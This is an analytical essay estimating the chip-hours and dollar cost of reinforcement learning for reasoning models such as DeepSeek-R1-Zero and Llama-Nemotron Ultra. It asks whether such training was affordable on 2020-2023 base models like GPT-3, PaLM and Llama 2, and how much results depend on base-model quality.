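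Nano, the smallest model in Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron family, scored 62.5% on AIME 2024 after distillation (fine-tuning on worked answers from other models), with no reasoning RL. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of comparable size, scored 10.0%. In Nvidia's early experiments, RL worked less well than distillation on the smaller models, and the company used reasoning RL only on the largest, Ultra.

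Fine-tuning on answers from R1 and other models brought Ultra close to R1's level but not past it. RL on science questions then raised its GPQA Diamond score to 76.0%, above R1's 71.5%. This stage used 576 H100 chips for about ten days. That is almost exactly as many GPU-hours as the RL for R1-Zero and R1 combined, although it concentrated on one field and started from a model that could already reason. Distillation left Ultra less to learn through RL, but each rollout still took a lot of compute because Ultra uses all of its 253 billion parameters for each token, nearly seven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses.

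You's article also converts Ultra's 140,000 H100-hours into about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 30% utilisation. That is less than 1% of the compute behind the Llama model from which Nvidia derived Ultra. At the 2% to 5% utilisation that R1-Zero seems to have achieved, the total would be 1.0 to 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. The article counted Ultra and R1 as the two known RL stages above 10²³ FLOP, but R1 now falls below that threshold, and Ultra may too.

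Even so, the article noted that Microsoft's and Nvidia's costs reveal little about the cost of o1 or o3, because the Microsoft and Nvidia models had first learned from existing reasoning models. Through distillation, DeepScaleR and Ultra gained some of their ability from work covered by DeepSeek's $294,000 and from the pretraining of V3, but neither model's bill includes those costs. This hardly matters to a developer today, because R1 is free to download. A laboratory in 2021 would have had no reasoning model to learn from and would have had to pay for the discovery itself.

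### RL as a share of all training

The stage-by-stage figures from 2026 do not show RL taking a small share of total compute in most projects, as would be expected if RL generally needed little compute. Two studies of specialised models add to these figures. *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about measurements over time, such as heart recordings. *SOLE-R1* (2026) trained a model to judge a robot's progress on its task from video.

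| Project | Continued pretraining | Fine-tuning | RL | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series model, each dataset | none listed | 0.7–1.5 H100-hours | 92–108 H100-hours | 98–99% |
| CantoneseLLM v2, both sizes | 302 TPU-hours | 283 GPU-hours | 1,697 GPU-hours | 74% |
| SOLE-R1 | none listed | 1,344 H100-hours | 384 H100-hours | 22% |
| Gnani-Evon v3.3 | 35,251 H200-hours | 17,205 H200-hours | 763 H200-hours | 1.4% |

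The shares are calculated from the published hours, assuming that SOLE-R1's RL used the same eight chips as its fine-tuning and, for CantoneseLLM v2, that an hour on Google's TPU chips equals an hour on a GPU. The fine-tuning column for CantoneseLLM v2 also includes a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Elsewhere, the Cantonese report gives only 327 hours for everything except RL, which would make RL's share larger. The time-series figures exaggerate the contrast between RL and fine-tuning, because fine-tuning adjusted only 16.5 million added parameters while RL adjusted all 4 billion.

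RL's share of a project's compute depends mostly on how much other training the project did, and is high when the project inherits nearly everything from an existing model. Cheng and colleagues continued pretraining on only 784 million tokens, since little written Cantonese exists, while the main pretraining phase for the Indian-language model covered 974 billion. The Indian-language model's RL run was also shorter, at 40 steps, compared with 400 and 300 for the two main Cantonese runs. R1-Zero's RL used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, which puts it closer to the projects that do a lot of their own pretraining.

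CantoneseLLM v2 also shows how little a GPU-hour total indicates about what RL achieved. Its developers gave their models the ability to follow instructions and reason without any training, by adding the difference between Qwen3's finished and base weights to their own. Fine-tuning then cut the larger model's average on a Cantonese test from 74.4 to 61.9. The later stages brought it back to 73.2, with RL responsible for most of the recovery. So RL mainly restored an ability the model had lost, though it also taught the model to reason consistently in Cantonese.

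The larger model needed four attempts at the main RL run. In the first two, its outputs lost variety, which leaves RL with fewer alternatives to learn from, and the third ran out of memory after two steps. These failures used about 775 GPU-hours and raised the RL stage's total from 1,697 to 2,472 GPU-hours. Raj and colleagues leave discarded runs and retries out of their figures, so their 763 hours are a minimum. Comparison experiments also add compute. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) lists 240 to 288 H200-hours for one RL run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each test of a design choice took another run of about that size.

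### Runs without either advantage

R1-Zero is the only run in the first table that clearly was neither limited to a narrow task nor trained on another model's reasoning. TinyZero also had no teacher model, but it learned only to solve its puzzles. DeepScaleR, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Llama-Nemotron Ultra all had teachers, and each had RL mainly in one field.

MiniMax-M1 is harder to classify, though its training was broad. It covered nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming problems, several thousand software bugs to fix, and 25,000 general requests that a reward model graded. The limit on rollout length rose from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, and by the end answers to AIME problems averaged more than 20,000 tokens. This helps explain why the run took over two and a half times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero.

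But MiniMax-M1 already scored 68% on AIME 2024 when RL began. Its developers had fine-tuned it on long worked answers, whose source *MiniMax-M1* doesn't identify. They also used an unnamed "strong reasoning model" to select mathematics problems of suitable difficulty. If another company's model wrote the answers, the run was subsidized in the same way as DeepScaleR. If they came from MiniMax's own earlier experiments, the $534,700 leaves out what the company paid to produce them.

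The RL cost also excludes the continued pretraining that MiniMax did before fine-tuning, which used 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, mathematics, code, books and reasoning. At the speed of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, adjusted for the larger number of active parameters in MiniMax's model, this would have taken about 1.7 million H800-hours, more than six times as many as the RL.

R1-Zero's $202,000 is therefore the best available guide to what an RL run costs a laboratory with no reasoning model to copy, but it applies to a very large base model. For a small one, the closest available figure is Luo and colleagues' estimate of 70,000 A100-hours, or about $83,000. That is less than half the cost of R1-Zero's run, but nearly 3,000 times TinyZero's $30.

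## The case that the RL stage was affordable from 2020

R1's RL project cost $294,000 in chip time, and OpenAI had spent several million dollars on GPT-3 almost five years earlier. One view is that any laboratory that could pretrain a large model in 2020 could also have paid for reasoning RL, so something other than cost must have delayed the method.

This comparison makes the RL stage look a little too affordable, because DeepSeek used much faster chips than OpenAI had in 2020 and its base model needs only about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3 (37 billion active parameters against 175 billion). A fair test has to estimate the cost of R1's RL on the older chips, and then with the older models as well. RL remains affordable after both adjustments, though the margin for GPT-3 is much thinner than the $294,000 figure suggests.

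### What laboratories spent on pretraining

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) puts GPT-3's pretraining at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens with V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017. Google followed in 2022 with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 780 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists PaLM's pretraining at 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's.

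*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used 3,311,616 A100-hours to pretrain the family's four models, including 1,720,320 for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. By the standard estimate, training that model on 2 trillion tokens took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 43%.

OpenAI has published neither figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop*, a list of the largest training runs, gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and describes it as similar to GPT-4 in training compute. An unconfirmed figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 has circulated widely, along with reports that OpenAI trained it on A100s.

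The dollar figures in the table come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. Stanford HAI and Epoch AI calculated them by multiplying chip-hours by cloud rental prices and adjusting for inflation.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Chips | Rental cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | V100 | $4.3 million |
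| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | TPU v4 | $12.4 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | not published | not published | roughly 2 × 10²⁵ | A100 (reported) | $78.4 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | A100 | $3.9 million |

Rental prices probably overstate what these companies paid, because large developers own their chips or negotiate discounts. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, instead counted the value the hardware loses during a run, at about 28% a year, and added electricity. This gave $40 million for GPT-4, about half the rental figure. They also estimated that the hardware for the entire development, including experiments, cost $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4.

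Other figures for GPT-4's training cost are higher. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was more than $100 million. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates $500 million, because it starts from OpenAI's reported company-wide spending rather than the chip time of one run.

Groups with less money also had large compute budgets by then. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on the models that preceded Llama 2, says the company developed them using 2,048 A100s for about five months, or roughly 7.5 million A100-hours. It also says that OPT, Meta's 2022 replication of GPT-3, took 34 days on 992 A100s, or about 810,000 A100-hours. The public research project behind BLOOM planned its main run around a million A100-hours, according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022).

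### R1's bill on older chips

How long R1's RL would have taken on 2020 chips depends on what limits the chip's speed. If arithmetic is the limit, the conversion should use peak FLOP per second. Memory speed is the better guide if the chip is limited mostly by how fast it can read data from memory, as it is when generating text.

The table converts R1's full 147,000 H800-hours both ways. The speeds are from the manufacturers' specifications, except for the arithmetic speed of Google's TPU v4, which Cottier and colleagues put at 28% of an H100's. The H100 and the H800 have the same 16-bit arithmetic speed.

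| Chip | FLOP per second (16-bit) | Bytes read per second | Chip-hours, by arithmetic speed | Chip-hours, by memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.35 × 10¹² | 147,000 | 147,000 |
| A100 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹² | 470,000 | 240,000 |
| TPU v4 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹² | 525,000 | 410,000 |
| V100 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 0.9 × 10¹² | 1,160,000 | 550,000 |

On A100s, the whole R1 project would have taken 7% to 14% of the A100-hours Meta spent pretraining the Llama 2 family. The second-smallest model in that family, with 13 billion parameters, took 369,000 A100-hours, near the middle of R1's range. At about $2.29 an hour, the rental price implied by Stanford's figure for Llama 2 70B, R1's RL would have cost between $550,000 and $1.1 million.

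If OpenAI achieved 20% utilisation (an assumption), GPT-3's pretraining took about 3.5 million V100-hours, and R1's RL would have needed 16% to 33% as many. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI with about 10,000 GPUs, which *GPT-4 Predictions* dates to May 2020. If those were V100s, R1's RL amounts to two to five days of the machine's time. Running it on a fifth of the machine for a few weeks would have been more sensible, since generation gains little from extra chips.

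The lower end of each range is probably nearer the truth, because R1-Zero's run used so little of its chips' arithmetic speed. However, DeepSeek-V3 was designed for 8-bit numbers, which neither the A100 nor the V100 can use for this kind of training. If the RL used 8-bit numbers throughout, the older chips would have had to move twice as many bytes. The gap in arithmetic speed would also double, because the H800's specifications list 8-bit arithmetic as twice as fast as 16-bit. The A100 range would then be roughly 480,000 to 930,000 hours, or 15% to 28% of the Llama 2 total. Denain and Wu's lower figure for the H800's 8-bit speed would lower the upper end to about 710,000 hours.

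Nothing about the method requires recent chips. DeepSeek did its own preparatory RL on A100s, and so did Luo and colleagues for DeepScaleR.

### The same recipe on older models

Converting the hours is only a partial test, because it keeps DeepSeek-V3 as the base model, and no laboratory had a comparable model in 2020. Running R1-Zero's recipe on the models that existed then is a harder test.

R1-Zero's run had about 5.3 million rollouts. At 8,000 tokens each, somewhat above the best estimate of their actual length, that makes 42.6 billion tokens. The model's size then drops out of the calculation, since a larger model makes RL and pretraining more expensive in the same proportion:

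RL share of pretraining FLOP = (8 × rollout tokens) ÷ (6 × pretraining tokens)

So the share depends only on how much text the developer used for pretraining. It is high for GPT-3 because OpenAI trained a very large model on little text by later standards. The table gives calculated results without a reference model (8 FLOP per parameter per token) and with one (10 FLOP per parameter per token). Nobody has carried out these runs.

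| Base model | RL FLOP at 8,000 tokens per rollout | Share of its pretraining FLOP | Longest text the model handles | Share if every rollout reaches that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.0–7.5 × 10²² | 19–24% | 2,048 tokens | 5–6% |
| PaLM | 1.8–2.3 × 10²³ | 7–9% | 2,048 tokens | 1.9–2.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4–3.0 × 10²² | 3–4% | 4,096 tokens | 1.5–1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3–1.6 × 10²² | 0.4–0.5% | 128,000 tokens | does not apply |

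GPT-4 is missing from this comparison because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many tokens it was trained on. Without a reference model, the RL stage's share would exceed 10% only if GPT-4 had been pretrained on fewer than about 570 billion tokens. That is unlikely, since PaLM, released a year earlier, was trained on 780 billion.

The 8,000-token figure is unrealistic because none of the three older models can handle a text that long. Using GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens instead lowers the share from 19% to 5%. Even 5% is slightly too high, because the limit must also cover the question, and DeepSeek's mathematics questions average 122 tokens according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

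Shorter rollouts take less compute, but they may also improve the model less, since R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the length limit. A laboratory that wanted long rollouts from GPT-3 would first have had to extend the length of text the model could handle. For DeepSeek-V3, that step took 4.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, so it need not have changed the budget much, assuming the techniques had been available.

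### What those runs would have cost

These FLOP shares understate the cost of RL, because generation uses chips inefficiently. The next table therefore gives the dollar cost of the 8,000-token runs at three levels of overall utilisation, the lowest being R1-Zero's rate of about 2%.

The calculation assumes that RL costs the same per chip-hour as pretraining. It also assumes pretraining utilisation of 20% for GPT-3 and 40% for PaLM, and uses a figure of 43% for Llama 2 70B. A reference model would increase RL compute by as much as a quarter.

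| Base model | Pretraining | RL at 10% utilisation | RL at 5% | RL at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $4.3 million | $1.6 million | $3.3 million | $8.2 million |
| PaLM | $12.4 million | $3.6 million | $7.2 million | $18 million |
| Llama 2 70B | $3.9 million | $0.5 million | $1.0 million | $2.4 million |

At R1-Zero's efficiency, RL on GPT-3 would have cost almost twice as much as pretraining GPT-3, although it would have needed only 19% as many FLOP. RL on Llama 2 70B at the same efficiency would have cost about 60% as much as pretraining the model.

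GPT-3's design affects which column is most realistic, because it makes long rollouts awkward. Each rollout needs a very large cache of earlier text. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 has 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, and each layer stores two rows of that width per token. At 2 bytes per number, that is up to 4.7 million bytes per token. A rollout of 8,000 tokens would fill about 38 gigabytes, while a V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory.

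Two servers with eight V100s each could hold GPT-3's parameters and about four rollouts of that length. With so few rollouts at a time, the chips would spend nearly all of generation reading from memory and use only about 2% of their arithmetic speed. The updates, which account for three quarters of the FLOP, could still run as efficiently as pretraining. Overall utilisation would then be about 7%, and waiting for the longest rollouts would lower it further. The 5% column is therefore a fair guess for GPT-3, which puts the price at about $3.3 million.

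Meta's Llama 2 70B was much better suited to this work because it used grouped-query attention, in which several parts of a layer share one cache. Based on the two models' dimensions, its cache is about 14 times smaller per token than GPT-3's.

The RL run would have cost $3.3 million in 2020, three quarters of the price of GPT-3. OpenAI had raised $1 billion in 2019, and leaks cited in the *report on frontier model training* put its 2022 spending on compute and data at over $400 million. But OpenAI did not treat a few million dollars as a small sum. When Brown and colleagues found a bug in the filter that removed test questions from GPT-3's training text, they did not retrain the model because of the cost. A speculative RL run would have faced the same objection.

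A laboratory could have tried the idea for less. Keeping to GPT-3's length limit reduces the 5% figure to about $840,000. OpenAI had also trained a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, on which the full 8,000-token run would have cost about $240,000. A laboratory would presumably have started with that smaller model, much as DeepSeek did with its 30-billion-parameter model.

### RL that OpenAI had already paid for

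OpenAI had already used this much compute for RL on a video game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019. Its training used about 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months.

The developers had changed the game settings and the network many times while training the first system, so they trained a second one, called Rerun, with the final settings from the start. Training Rerun took about 150 petaflop/s-days, and it won over 98% of its games against the first system.

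OpenAI's next large RL effort was on language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to give answers people prefer. Contractors compared the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their judgments. It then used RL to train the model to give answers that the reward model scored higher. The RL run on the 175-billion-parameter model took 60 petaflop/s-days, and the supervised fine-tuning before it took 4.9.

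The table converts these figures to FLOP and sets them beside R1-Zero's.

| RL run | FLOP | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, 2018–2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | 21% |
| Rerun, 2019 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |
| R1-Zero, 2025 (estimate) | 1.0–1.3 × 10²² | 3–4% |
| R1-Zero's rollouts on GPT-3 (hypothetical) | 6.0–7.5 × 10²² | 19–24% |

Rerun, which OpenAI trained in 2019 to play the video game Dota 2, used about as many FLOP as R1-Zero's RL. OpenAI Five used about as many as the hypothetical run on GPT-3. OpenAI's true totals were higher if Berner and colleagues counted only the compute used to update the model and not the compute used to choose moves.

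The money was therefore available, and so was much of the engineering. OpenAI Five's training system already used separate groups of machines to play games and to update the network, with up to 1,536 GPUs doing the updates. It also dealt with slow rollouts. A training game could last two hours, and early in the project the machines sent in data only when a game was complete. By then the data was so old that learning from it often made the network worse, so OpenAI switched to sending short pieces of each game about once a minute.

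OpenAI Five is a limited precedent, though. Its network had about 159 million parameters, a thousandth of GPT-3's, so the same number of FLOP allowed far more practice. A mathematics rollout also gets no reward until the final answer. The game OpenAI Five played gave rewards along the way, for example when a character died or collected resources, so short pieces of a game were useful for training.

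InstructGPT is the closer comparison because it used the same 175-billion-parameter model that a reasoning run would have used. It needed 256,000 rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives the InstructGPT count and puts the training at about 0.2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, while OpenAI's own figures give 1.6%. OpenAI's figure is probably higher because the company also trained the model on pretraining text during RL to stop it from losing other skills, which took compute but produced no rollouts.

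By 2023 Meta was doing similar work on a larger scale, collecting 1.4 million human comparisons to train the reward models for Llama 2's chat versions. Reasoning RL avoids the expense of human comparisons because a program checks the answers, so in this respect it was cheaper than the RL that laboratories were already doing.

### What reasoning RL would have been worth

The benefit of the RL stage was probably large. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining a model without reasoning training would have needed to match one with it. Its researchers took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores. They then used the curve to find how much pretraining compute would match the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the ordinary model's pretraining compute.

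The result on GPQA Diamond was about nine for o1 compared with GPT-4o. Two sets of mathematics problems gave similar results, as did a comparison of two Claude models, with a range from 1 to 100 and a central estimate of 10. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

Applied to GPT-3, a tenfold gain would be equivalent to 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, slightly more than PaLM's total. That much pretraining would have cost about $43 million at GPT-3's price per FLOP. A gain of roughly this size can make a large difference in mathematics. *Llama 2* lists GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, as 92.0% and PaLM's as 56.5%. GPT-4 used perhaps eight times as much compute as PaLM, though better data and methods must account for some of the improvement.

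The tenfold figure needs heavy discounting, however. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so part of the gain comes from extra computation each time someone uses the model. In the Claude comparison, turning on extended thinking made answers 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI attributes roughly equal parts of the gain to training and to longer thinking, which would put training alone at a factor of about three. The estimate is also based on few models and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

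The RL run would have been worth the expense even if it had improved the model only as much as tripling its pretraining compute. Tripling GPT-3's pretraining compute would have cost another $8.6 million, compared with $3.3 million for the RL run. This assumes the gain would have been the same for a model of that generation.

OpenAI also had its own evidence that RL was worth the money. The InstructGPT paper found that training on human preferences made a model more helpful to users than making it 100 times larger did. It concluded that, for the time being, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective for OpenAI's customers' requests than training larger models. But the gain was in following instructions. On standard language tests, InstructGPT did little or no better than GPT-3, so a reader in 2022 had no particular reason to expect a similar jump in mathematics.

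### From affordable to possible

Based on these budgets, the RL run was affordable by 2023 for any company that could pretrain a model like Llama 2 70B. OpenAI could have afforded it in 2020, although the full version on the largest GPT-3 would have been a major expense.

The run might still not have worked. Every figure for the older models is based on the assumption that 5.3 million rollouts would have improved them as much as they improved DeepSeek-V3. But a weaker base model needs more rollouts, so the compute needed for RL depends on the base model's ability.

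DeepSeek-V3 started at a pass rate of 15.6% on AIME 2024. If it had solved every training problem at that rate, about 93% of the groups of 16 rollouts would have contained at least one correct answer. The next table lists how many more rollouts a weaker model would need to start with as many such groups, and how this would change GPT-3's share without a reference model.

| Starting pass rate | Groups with a correct answer | Rollouts needed, relative to DeepSeek-V3 | RL as a share of GPT-3's pretraining FLOP |
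|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% | 1 | 19% |
| 1% | 15% | 6 | 120% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 59 | 1,100% |

These multiples are upper bounds, because the pass rate rises as soon as the model starts to learn. A laboratory could also choose easier problems. Llama 2 70B, given a few worked examples in the prompt, solved 56.8% of GSM8K. Meta reports an average of 35.2% across GSM8K and the harder MATH collection, which implies about 13.6% on MATH alone, not far below DeepSeek-V3's starting point on AIME. Llama 2 70B therefore gave enough correct answers for RL to begin with roughly the calculated amount of compute, at least on problems of that difficulty.

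Besides producing some correct answers, the model must be able to build on them by learning to check its work or to try another approach when the first one fails. The smallest model in the TinyZero experiments never managed this, even on a number puzzle. The argument from affordability holds only if at least one of GPT-3, PaLM or Llama 2 could have learned to do it, and the budgets of 2020 to 2023 don't show whether any of them could.

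## The case that compute limited the base model, not the RL

A second view is that RL takes little compute only when the base model already solves some of the problems, and that building such a model was the expensive part. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued this when R1 came out, calling having a good, cheap base model "most of the difficulty".

The view combines two claims. One is that the results of RL depend heavily on the base model, and the evidence for this is good. The other is that training a good enough base model took too much compute before about 2023. That second claim is convincing for 2020 but much less so for 2022, when Google trained PaLM with almost as much compute as DeepSeek later used for V3.

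### The price of a correct answer

At a pass rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a correct answer. A group of 512 would contain one 40% of the time, but it would take 32 times as much compute. Larger groups don't solve the problem because a model with pass rate p needs about 1/p rollouts for each correct answer, whatever the group size.

The next table applies this to GPT-3, assuming rollouts of 2,000 tokens, which is close to the model's context limit. It counts only the compute for generating the rollouts, because a developer can skip the update when every rollout in a group fails.

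| Pass rate | Rollouts per correct answer | FLOP per correct answer | Correct answers for the price of GPT-3's pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 6 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 70 million |
| 1% | 100 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 4.5 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 450,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million | 7 × 10²⁰ | 450 |

R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have included about 830,000 correct answers even if its pass rate had never improved. With a pass rate of 0.1%, GPT-3 would have needed nearly twice its pretraining compute to produce that many. With a pass rate of one in a million, RL could hardly have begun. Each correct answer takes less compute once the model starts to improve, but the model has to produce the first ones at its initial pass rate.

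The average pass rate can also mislead, because RL needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. If a model always solves 15.6% of the problems and never solves the others, all its answers to a given problem earn the same reward, and it learns nothing from GRPO.

### How pretraining changed the results of RL in chess models

Shen and colleagues measured how much RL benefits from better pretraining. Training dozens of large language models from scratch would have cost too much, so they used chess, where 81 tokens are enough to write any move. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing one, and ran RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only when it found every move of the solution.

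They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, and fitted one formula to the results:

score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP)

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case human games. The first term is the score a model reaches with 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. Ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by that score (a rank correlation of 0.99). The second term is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grew with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. A better-pretrained model therefore scored higher after the same amount of RL and gained more from additional RL.

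More RL could not fully make up for weak pretraining. Shen and colleagues took ten versions of the 20-million-parameter model, which differed in how much pretraining they had received, and ran RL long enough to estimate the score each would reach with unlimited RL compute. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and versions with lower pretraining loss tended to have higher estimates.

The best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%, with nearly all compute belonging in pretraining when the budget was small. The fitted formula gives a similar trend across model sizes, from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is.

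These results only partly support the view. Pretraining mattered a great deal, but RL raised pass@1 in every run, so the experiments did not show a level of pretraining below which RL was useless. The fine-tuning stage, which R1-Zero lacked, probably helped by giving even weak models some practice at the task before RL began.

The percentages probably don't carry over to language models, because the loss in chess fell much faster with additional data than it does for ordinary text. The formula also became less accurate outside the range of sizes used to fit it. It usually predicted the score of a left-out run to within about 2 points, but the typical error rose to about 5 when Shen and colleagues left out all the runs of the largest model.

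They also tested the main pattern on mathematics. They pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web text, and saved 14 versions along the way, the earliest after 10 billion tokens. Each version then went through the same fine-tuning and the same RL on about 25,000 problems. As in chess, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. The test used only one model size, but its results make it less likely that the pattern is specific to chess.

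### One RL recipe on three language models

Kazakov and Javat (2026) found a much sharper difference among larger models. In *Structure Over Scale*, they ran the same RL recipe on three base models with about 8 billion parameters each, without fine-tuning them first. They trained the models on 5,399 of the hardest problems in a large mathematics collection. The FLOP column applies the standard estimate to the published token counts.

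| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Best score on hard mathematics after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 trillion | 7.5 × 10²³ | 3.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 84.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B had more than twice GPT-3's pretraining compute, yet RL on these problems barely improved it. An initial pass rate close to zero would explain this. On MATH, an easier set of problems, it reached about 30%, compared with 76% to 79% for Qwen.

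The size of the gap is less certain than the table suggests. Qwen's 84.0% comes from one run, but the average over three runs of the same method was 75.1%. The two weaker models also had to learn the required answer format through RL, and Kazakov and Javat trained only small sets of added parameters in them. These models might have done better if all their parameters had been trained, or if they had started RL already able to use the format.

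It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to compute. Qwen used only about 2.3 times as much compute as Llama, and Kazakov and Javat point out that the models also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training data. A factor of 2.3 seems too small to explain a jump from 4% to 84% unless there is a sharp threshold, and none appeared in the chess experiments. The content of the training data is a more plausible explanation.

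### Whether RL can go beyond the base model

If RL only brings out answers that the base model can already produce, the base model sets a hard limit on what RL can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue roughly this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem.

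The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The base model could also solve almost all the problems that the RL version could.

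Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the base model solved. In primary-school arithmetic, 24 of 25 problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. In AIME 2024, 5 of 6 did, excluding one unclear case.

By contrast, a model trained by distillation on R1's outputs beat its base model however many attempts the two were given, so it had learned to solve problems that the base model could not. Before 2024, however, there was no reasoning model to distill from.

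Other researchers disagree that RL adds nothing new. In two 2025 replies described by Shen and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues found that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones, and Sun and colleagues found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can go beyond the base model when it follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier to harder problems.

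The chess experiments fall between the two positions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. In the 50-million-parameter model, a single sharpening factor accounted for only about 17% of the change, which suggests that RL did more than make the model more confident in its existing preferences.

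The disagreement matters less than it might seem for the models of 2020 to 2023. Both sides make RL depend on pretraining, since a model needs the old skills before it can combine them. And even if Yue and colleagues are right, an old model might have had a lot to gain. Suppose it had a 50% chance of solving a problem in 256 independent attempts. Its pass rate would be only 0.27%, and about 4% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a correct answer. RL would start slowly, but by their account it could turn some of those rare successes into reliable ones. Their results suggest the trained model's pass@1 would still be well below the base model's pass@256, since the gap was more than 40 points for all six RL algorithms they compared.

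### What a base model as good as V3 would have cost

Pretraining V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 2024 methods. Training a base model of the same quality with older methods would have taken more, because the compute needed for a given level of performance falls every year as algorithms and data improve.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that this requirement halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The estimate comes from 231 language models, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) dates to between 2012 and 2023. Several other estimates are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes one estimate of about 3 times a year and another of about 4, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of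 2 to 6.

Estimates based on test scores are often higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability and used it to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach each level fell. Its main method gives a gain of 6 times a year, according to Anson Ho's February 2026 article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess in that article for all of training is 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

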